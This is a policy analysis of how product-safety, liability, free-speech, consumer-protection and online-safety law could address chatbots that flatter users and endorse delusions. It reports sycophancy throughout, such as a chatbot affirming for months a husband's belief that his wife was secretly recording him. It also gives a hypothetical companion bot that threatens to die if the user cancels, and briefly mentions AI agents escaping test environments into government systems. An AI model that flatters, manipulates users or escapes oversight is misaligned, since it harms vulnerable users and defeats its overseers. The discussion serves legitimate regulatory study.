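Legislators could instead regulate training, for example by forbidding companies to reward a model for users' approval. Such a rule would apply before the chatbot had said anything. A company could argue that choosing a model's raters is like choosing a newspaper's editors, and that the government objects to the training only because it dislikes the replies. The rule would probably be easier to defend than a limit on agreement, but it would achieve less. A company could obey it and still release a sycophantic chatbot, because AI judges can reward flattery too.

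### Does Section 230 cover text that a chatbot writes?

Under Section 230, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information provided by somebody else. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta. The protection applies only to information that someone else provided, and the statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

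A chatbot company could argue that its model learned from other people's writing and merely rearranges it. Section 230 covers companies that offer tools to "digest", "organize" or "reorganize" content, which seems to describe a chatbot summarising a web page. But a chatbot usually composes new sentences. At the 2023 argument in Gonzalez v. Google, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics would go beyond digesting content and so fall outside the protection. His remark doesn't bind any court, but his reading of the statute is the more natural one.

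The company's position is stronger when its chatbot quotes a web page word for word or repeats persona instructions that a user wrote. In a delusion case, the user did supply the belief, as the company might point out, but the complaint is about the chatbot's confirmation of it, which the user didn't write.

Courts have hardly tested these arguments. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit brought against OpenAI on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams's son. But The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the dispute over dismissal concerned a parallel case in state court, so the judge did not rule on immunity. Congress could settle the immunity question by amending Section 230, but it can't change the First Amendment by ordinary legislation.

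### How design claims got round Section 230

Lawyers suing social media companies have had to deal with Section 230 more directly, because users write most of what those platforms show. They overcame it in Lemmon v. Snap (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Many users believed, wrongly, that the app would reward them for going faster than 100 miles an hour. Three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the car reached 123 miles an hour.

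The parents of two of them sued Snap for negligent design. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the case proceed. It reasoned that Snap could have made the app safer by removing the filter or the incentive to speed, without changing or monitoring what users posted. The parents were therefore suing Snap as the maker of a product, not as a publisher.

The social-media addiction cases extend that reasoning to endless scrolling, notifications and videos that play automatically. Legal Theory Blog's *Burke on Section 230 and Design Defects* (2026) describes Caitlin Burke's study of 70 complaints alleging that such features were product defects. She argues that claimants found a way around Section 230 by separating a product's architecture from the speech it transmits, and that this method could extend to AI. Her study covers only what lawyers alleged, but courts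 have begun to accept the distinction between architecture and speech.

Juries reached the first two large verdicts on 24 and 25 March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety and enabling child sexual exploitation. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who said the platforms' design had addicted her when she was young.

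Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that other people's content, not the platform, had addicted the woman, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed the woman "regardless of any of the content", according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Meta and Google both planned to appeal. More than 3,300 similar suits were pending in California's state courts and about 2,400 in a federal court.

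Higher courts have mostly let the cases continue. Nevada's Supreme Court ruled against Meta in April, holding that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected the disputed features. MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reports that Meta has also asked the US Supreme Court to review a Massachusetts decision that Section 230 doesn't bar such claims. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals in the federal cases, but only because the companies had appealed too early. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the US Supreme Court has declined to hear every recent petition about Section 230. If Nevada and Massachusetts are among the 47 states that settled with Meta, the Court may never need to decide their cases.

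Meta's petition identifies a real tension in the Nevada ruling. The court held that Section 230 didn't cover the features because they were Meta's own choices, then held that those choices weren't expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect. The two laws set different tests, so both holdings can be right. Snap, for example, chose to build its speed filter, but rewarding speeding expressed very little.

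Section 230 is a weaker defence in chatbot cases than in social media cases because the company's model writes the replies. The First Amendment is a stronger one because the alleged defect often lies in the words. Judge Kuhl could tell the jury to ignore the content of Instagram posts, but a jury can't decide whether a chatbot was sycophantic without considering what it said.

### Warnings, public logs and confidential reports

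The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Mei argues that courts can easily treat required disclosures and risk assessments as compelled speech. The main exception comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), which lets a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

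| Required statement | Who receives it | Main weakness in court |
|---|---|---|
| "You are talking to an AI" | Users | Few, outside fiction |
| "This chatbot may worsen delusions" | Users | Scientists disagree about the cause |
| A log of "delusional outputs" | Public | The label condemns the product |
| Results of a standard test | Public | The company may dispute what the test measures |
| Test data, versions and dates | Regulator | Weakest grounds for challenge |

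In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that California couldn't compel a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most scientific bodies disagreed with the warning. A warning about delusions would face the same objection. In 2019 the same court blocked a San Francisco health warning on advertisements for sugary drinks because it would have filled a fifth of each advertisement. A company would probably call the attorneys general's permanent on-screen warning too burdensome as well.

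Public incident logs are easier to defend if they contain only facts, such as the date, the chatbot's version and whether a user went to hospital. A company shouldn't have to declare that its chatbot caused the illness, or call a reply "delusional" if it disagrees. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The regulator could avoid much of the problem by publishing incident figures itself, because the government would then be the speaker.

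Keeping reports confidential reduces the First Amendment risk but doesn't eliminate it. Another California law required online companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the state on request. The state pointed out that the assessments would stay confidential. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit still found the requirement probably unconstitutional, because companies had to give opinions about which content might harm children. A duty to hand over test results and injury reports would require companies to provide records rather than opinions.

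### The most and least exposed tools

Defect reports are the least vulnerable of the three tools to legal challenge, provided the law requires only facts. A company could report that its chatbot affirmed 60 of 1,000 test messages without agreeing that 60 is too many. A duty to report any "dangerous" conversation would be easier to challenge, because the company would have to judge the danger of particular ideas. Incident disclosure is almost as safe from challenge when the company reports only to a regulator, but less so when it must publish the information or notify users.

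Recalls are the most exposed to free-speech challenges, because they stop a company from supplying words that people want to read. A temporary rollback ordered before a full hearing would be especially vulnerable, because courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, orders that block speech before a court has found it unlawful. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censors to hold back a film only briefly before going to a judge. A regulator that ordered a rollback should expect to go to court just as quickly, with its test results ready within days.

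The regulator would have a stronger case if the fault lay in a feature such as memory. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The closure stopped the shop from selling books, but the state's complaint had nothing to do with them. A recall for storing false notes about users could rely on similar reasoning, but a recall for agreeing with users couldn't, because the complaint would be about the chatbot's replies.

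Whatever the fault, the order should limit how often it occurs and let the company decide how to comply. An order requiring the chatbot to contradict users would compel speech as well as restrict it. If the company only had to keep the fault rate below 3 per cent, the chatbot could ask a question, suggest another explanation or decline to take a side.

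## Would another kind of regulation work better?

Product-safety duties do little for someone who has already been hurt, and the American and British versions probably don't cover a chatbot used in a browser. Each of the main alternatives avoids at least one of these weaknesses but has others. The table compares them by when they apply, who must prove what, which harms they cover and who enforces them.

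| Approach | When it acts | Who must prove what | Harms it reaches | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product-safety duties | After release, ideally before injury | Company reports signs of danger; regulator proves the danger if the company disputes it | Death, injury, illness | Safety regulator |
| Compensation | After injury | Claimant proves fault or defect, and causation | Mainly death, bodily injury, diagnosed illness | Injured people |
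| Duty of care | Before and after release | Company documents its precautions; enforcer shows they were inadequate | Whatever the statute lists | Regulator, courts or both |
| Approval before sale | Before release | Company proves that benefits outweigh risks | Health effects that trials can detect | Specialist regulator |
| Self-declared conformity | Before release | Company declares that it meets the rules; authority shows it doesn't | Dangers the rules describe | Market inspectors |
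| US consumer protection | Usually after complaints | Government proves deception or unfairness | Includes financial loss | Federal Trade Commission, states |
| EU manipulation ban | Any time | Authority proves manipulation and actual or likely harm | Physical, psychological, financial | National authorities, AI Office |
| UK online-safety law | Before and after release | Company assesses risks; regulator proves a failure | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | Ofcom |

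### Compensation without opening the black box

Nobody can fully explain why a language model wrote a particular reply, but Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts usually don't need such an explanation to assign liability. Some lawyers doubt this. Abraham and Sharkey's reasoning is that a judge can ask whether the company behaved reasonably, or whether the design was defective, without knowing what happened inside the model. They would use negligence for some AI applications and harms, and product liability, strict liability or new statutes for others. A court could then treat a chatbot's memory as a product feature and consider whether the company's slow response to complaints was negligent.

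Courts can also act sooner than regulators, because a bereaved family can sue without waiting for a new law. But courts act only after somebody has been hurt.

Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability can be "actively perverse", because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. A company that studies whether its chatbot causes psychosis may produce evidence for people who later sue it. He therefore wants regulation in advance, with officials or neutral experts who can investigate for themselves. He is writing about the most capable models, but the problem is at least as bad for companion chatbots, because few outsiders can study how the chatbots affect people over months.

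Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence law to emotional and economic injuries when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. He would add a malfunction rule like the one in product liability, where a court can sometimes infer a defect from how the product failed. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* (2025) mentions a mental-health chatbot that gave diet advice instead of emotional support. Such a rule would suit that kind of failure.

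Neither change would clearly help the man whose chatbot agreed for four months that his wife was secretly recording him. A friend who deliberately fed his suspicions to break up the marriage might be committing a serious wrong, but the chatbot behaved more like a friend who agreed with him every evening to keep the peace, which would not be a serious wrong.

### A duty to take care

A statutory duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes one for chatbots that minors use. The duty would cover design, development and operation, and companies would have to test their chatbots for risks to minors and publish the results. The group cites a survey in which 86 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI, and points out that no federal law specifically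 requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children.

The duty has an advantage over a fixed test. If a company makes its chatbot message lonely teenagers first, a regulator's standard test conversations may not cover the new feature, but the company would still have to consider the feature's foreseeable effects. Legislators could also list emotional dependence among the harms, so that a diagnosed illness would not be required.

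The drawback of a duty of care is that nobody knows in advance what counts as reasonable. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI designed with stronger safeguards. The charity Common Sense Media still rated it an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 because it didn't reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a duty of care would probably have made OpenAI catch and fix this before release. It might have, but OpenAI could have argued that its extra safeguards were reasonable precautions, and a court might have taken years to decide.

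The proposal also covers only minors. Most of the people in the delusion cases were adults, including the suspicious husband.

### Like medicine or like an air fryer?

British calls for tougher rules have included testing chatbots "like medicine" and testing them "like air fryers", but medicines and air fryers are regulated under very different systems.

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in Britain must run trials and give the evidence to the medicines regulator. The company can't sell the medicine until the regulator decides that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use.

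The maker of an air fryer doesn't need such permission. It checks the design against the electrical-safety rules, usually by following a published technical standard. It keeps records, signs a declaration that the product conforms, marks it and starts selling. An official may never look at the air fryer unless somebody complains or an inspector picks it for a check.

Medical device regulation falls between the two. Makers of the simplest devices, such as ordinary bandages, declare for themselves that their products meet the rules, while riskier devices need an outside assessment. In principle, a therapy chatbot could go through that process. But software generally counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a company can usually avoid these rules by calling its chatbot a companion or an assistant.

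Approval before sale doesn't suit a general chatbot well. A medicine treats a named condition, but people use ChatGPT for tax returns, break-ups and bread recipes, and a regulator can't weigh the benefits of every use. A chatbot may also change every few weeks, unlike a pill with a fixed formula. American device rules partly solve this problem by letting the regulator approve a plan for future software changes in advance. But a trial would still need tens of thousands of people to detect a harm as rare as psychosis.

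A podcast host suggested a good way to weigh these costs in an interview with Abraham (2026), in *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*: a safety policy should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Suppose a company makes ten updates. One causes 30 extra hospital admissions a week, and each of the other nine prevents 5. If a regulator takes 26 weeks to review each update, delaying the nine good updates leads to 1,170 more admissions. Even if the review always catches the bad update, requiring approval reduces total admissions only if the company would otherwise have left that update in place for more than 39 weeks.

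These figures are invented, but they show that approval is most useful for harm that is hard to notice after release. This favours approval for chatbots, because psychosis among their users is very hard to notice. A fast review would also strengthen the case for it. In the United States, however, a company would probably call compulsory approval a prior restraint on speech.

The air-fryer model is cheaper and quicker, but it relies on a technical standard. Engineers agree on how hot an air fryer's handle may get. They have no comparable limit for how often a chatbot may endorse a delusion. A company that declared its chatbot safe today would therefore largely be making up its own test. Self-declaration becomes much more useful once a regulator has set a limit, such as 3 per cent of standard conversations. A company would then have to sign its name to a result before release, and a false declaration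 would be easy to punish.

### Deception and unfairness

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act whether or not a chatbot is a product. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC can use this type of inquiry even when it doesn't suspect a company of breaking the law. The inquiry itself doesn't require the companies to change their chatbots.

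To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company misled reasonable consumers about something important. An advertisement calling a chatbot "safe for teenagers" might qualify. A company that makes no promises is harder to act against, and the FTC would then have to prove unfairness, meaning a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The suspicious husband had no way to see the chatbot's error, so he could hardly have avoided it. But under FTC policy since 1980, emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair. His lost savings would count more readily than his distress, whereas under product-safety law the distress would count more readily.

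The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first breach of the general ban, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Many states can fine a company for a first breach. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI relies largely on the state's consumer-protection law, so the state doesn't have to prove that the app caused a particular child's death.

Character.AI's bankruptcy makes it especially important whether the state or private plaintiffs enforce the law. Bankruptcy normally freezes private injury suits against a company. A state can usually continue a case to protect the public, but it can't collect a fine while the freeze lasts. Even if the state wins, another company may be using the technology by then. Americans for Responsible Innovation report that Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to it. An order against Character.AI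 may not bind a new licensee, whereas a product-safety rule would apply to any company that supplied the chatbot.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Since February 2025, companies have not been allowed to supply systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if this leads people to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

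The ban covers some harms that product-safety law does not. The European Commission's guidelines include financial harm as well as physical and psychological harm, so the husband's savings could count. An authority that finds a breach can also order the company to withdraw the system, so it could remove a browser chatbot without first establishing that a chatbot is an "item" under the General Product Safety Regulation.

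Sycophancy is still an awkward fit. "Purposefully" suggests a design aimed at influencing people, and OpenAI didn't want its April 2025 update to flatter users so much. The Commission helps a little by recognising in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques through training on human feedback. But the authority must also prove that the chatbot changed a decision. The husband was suspicious before he asked his first question, and the company would argue that he would have searched the house for microphones anyway. If he became ill without making any harmful decision, the first ban might not apply.

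The ban is therefore best suited to flagrant cases, such as a companion chatbot that threatens to die if its user cancels the subscription.

### British online-safety law

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share what it produces, but not a standalone chatbot that does neither. When Ofcom investigated sexualised images made with Grok, it could act against X, where people shared the images, but couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

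On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on closing this gap (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Parliament had already given ministers the necessary power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The consultation ends on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Companies would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it.

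Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with $10 billion in qualifying revenue, the limit would be $1 billion, almost 60 times the CPSC's current maximum for a related series of violations.

The proposed extension covers only illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so Ofcom could act if a chatbot urged a user to kill himself. But it isn't a crime to agree with a man that his wife is recording him, so Ofcom would have no power over that reply, even if the chatbot repeated it many times.

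### "Guardrails for growth"

British MPs have identified two of the same missing powers, though they were mainly thinking of other dangers. *Guardrails for growth*, a report from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dated 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it isn't a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when the institute's assessment differs from their own.

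The MPs concentrate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Their examples include AI agents that escaped from test environments and got into government systems. A law written for such cases might define incidents too narrowly to include a psychiatric admission, as California's SB 53 does, and it might exempt companion apps built on small models. The committee's other recommendations, on liability, whistleblower protection and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, could help more with chatbots.

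Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a new oversight body in September (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee wanted to regulate the whole AI supply chain, which would include both the developer of a model and the company that puts the model in a toy panda.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has moved in the same direction. On 30 November he set out four principles, including rapid incident reporting by developers and independent checks on how they manage risks, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, thought the principles echoed its report. Burnham described them as the start of a conversation and announced no bill. He too was talking mostly about cyber-attacks and the loss of human control.

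### What tougher rules could take away

A company can comply with a rule about children by excluding them. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* makes this criticism of the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress that would ban AI companions for minors. The bill covers chatbots whose responses are "not fully predetermined by the developer", which includes nearly every modern chatbot, even one that a 16-year-old uses for chemistry homework. California's governor vetoed a state bill in 2025 for a similar reason.

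The critics have a good case. Excluding teenagers from the well-known services may send them to worse ones, and Americans for Responsible Innovation themselves note that teenagers may choose chatbots with fewer safeguards without telling their parents. Public Knowledge prefer a version for minors with the risky features removed. They also worry about small open-source developers, who can't control what others do with their models and may face the same liability as OpenAI without its money. A regulator could ease that burden by placing most duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public.

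Regulation can also increase surveillance beyond age checks, because officials looking for injuries may want medical records. Senator Markey's office (2026) objected in September to reports that the CPSC was pressing hospitals for the names, birthdates, addresses and diagnoses of all their emergency patients. For decades the agency had tracked product injuries using records without names, and it needed follow-up investigations in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Investigators of chatbot injuries could do the same, asking for a patient's identity only when a case needed a closer look. But the reported demands give people reason to doubt that a regulator would keep to that limit.

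OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive after Adam Raine's death, then announced in October 2025 that it could safely relax most of the restrictions. A duty of care that ignored unhelpful refusals would encourage companies to leave such restrictions in place, and some users would lose support they value.

### Who would do the enforcing?

Even a well-written duty needs an authority with enough staff, money and independence to enforce it. The CPSC is better placed to do this than it was in the spring, when it had a single commissioner. Two more arrived in August and September 2026, restoring its quorum, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Before that, the agency had relied on a vote by a departing commissioner and the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, to delegate almost all of its powers to the chairman, and no court had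 ruled on whether that was lawful, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. A company penalised in that period might try to argue in its defence that the delegation was unlawful.

Funding is a bigger worry. In 2025 the agency asked Congress to cut its funding by 10.5 per cent and its staff by 14 per cent, and to move its work into the health department, according to Bicycle Retailer's *CPSC proposes reorganization, budget reduction, and staff cuts* (2025). Product Safety Letter reported that the agency requested $135 million for 2027 and planned to keep the equivalent of 459 full-time staff. That budget equals about five days' revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

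Opinions differ on how well the CPSC is coping. It publicised an October report in which its inspector general praised the leadership's willingness to change but still listed managing resources as a challenge. Former staff fear that the agency is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). Either way, the agency is small and already monitors thousands of kinds of product, and its acting chairman doesn't want it to take on chatbots.

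In Britain, different bodies hold the skills and the powers needed to regulate chatbots. The AI Security Institute can test a model but can't order a company to withdraw it. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can pursue recalls of dangerous goods, but Parliament has limited its new rule-making powers to tangible items. Ofcom is probably the best placed of the three to enforce rules on chatbots, because it can impose large fines, has experience with software companies and collects fees from the larger firms it regulates.

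American states have filled some of the gap left by the federal government. The podcast Margin of Thought described state attorneys general opening investigations and legislatures passing AI laws, and predicted no federal action for two to three years. The federal government might instead stop the states from acting. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and asking officials to draft a federal law to override them.

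An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Under the order, the proposed federal law should spare states' child-safety rules, which would protect a state law like the GUARD Act but leave rules for adults open to being overridden. The order also called for the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state requirements to alter AI models' "truthful outputs". States could fairly answer that limiting a chatbot's endorsement of delusions makes its output more truthful. An override aimed at AI laws might also not affect general consumer-protection and injury law, so states would be unwise to rely only on new chatbot statutes.

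### Rules that would cover one another's gaps

The best combination would be self-declaration before release and product-safety duties afterwards. A company would run the regulator's standard test and sign a declaration of the results. If the chatbot did worse on a later test, the company would report the defect and the regulator could order a rollback. This would avoid months of delay for ordinary updates while letting officials stop a bad one.

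Compensation would help people whom the regulator was too late to protect. Compensation and regulation would also support each other, because an injured user in the EU could use a chatbot's failure in a mandatory test to have it presumed defective. Consumer-protection law would cover false promises and lost savings. A duty of care would cover foreseeable dangers that had no test yet, and it should protect vulnerable adults as well as children.

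Approval before sale makes the most sense for chatbots that companies offer as treatment for mental illness, because these have a definite purpose and a trial can measure whether patients get better. Regulators should decide which chatbots need approval based on what they do and how companies market them. Otherwise, a therapy app could avoid approval by adding a disclaimer that it isn't therapy.

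Legislators would have to make sure that federal regulation didn't block injury lawsuits. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device barred most state-law injury claims over its design. A patient injured by an approved therapy chatbot might therefore lose the right to sue. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, by contrast, meeting a federal safety rule doesn't excuse a company from liability. A chatbot law should include the same provision.

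Each jurisdiction lacks a different part of this combination. The EU has modern liability rules and the manipulation ban but needs to settle whether its product-safety regulation covers software. Britain could extend its 2025 product-safety Act beyond tangible items, which would let ministers create the missing power to stop both ordinary chatbots and frontier models. American states could build most of the system if Congress let them.

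Dependence would remain the hardest harm to cover. A guest on Tech Policy Press' *AI Companions and the Law* worried about people harmed by chatbots in ways the law doesn't recognise, and proposed the term "digital attachment disorder". A duty of care could cover such harm, and a state could sue a company that hid its efforts to make users dependent. But none of these laws gives an authority a clear reason to intervene when an adult knowingly chooses the attachment and never becomes ill.
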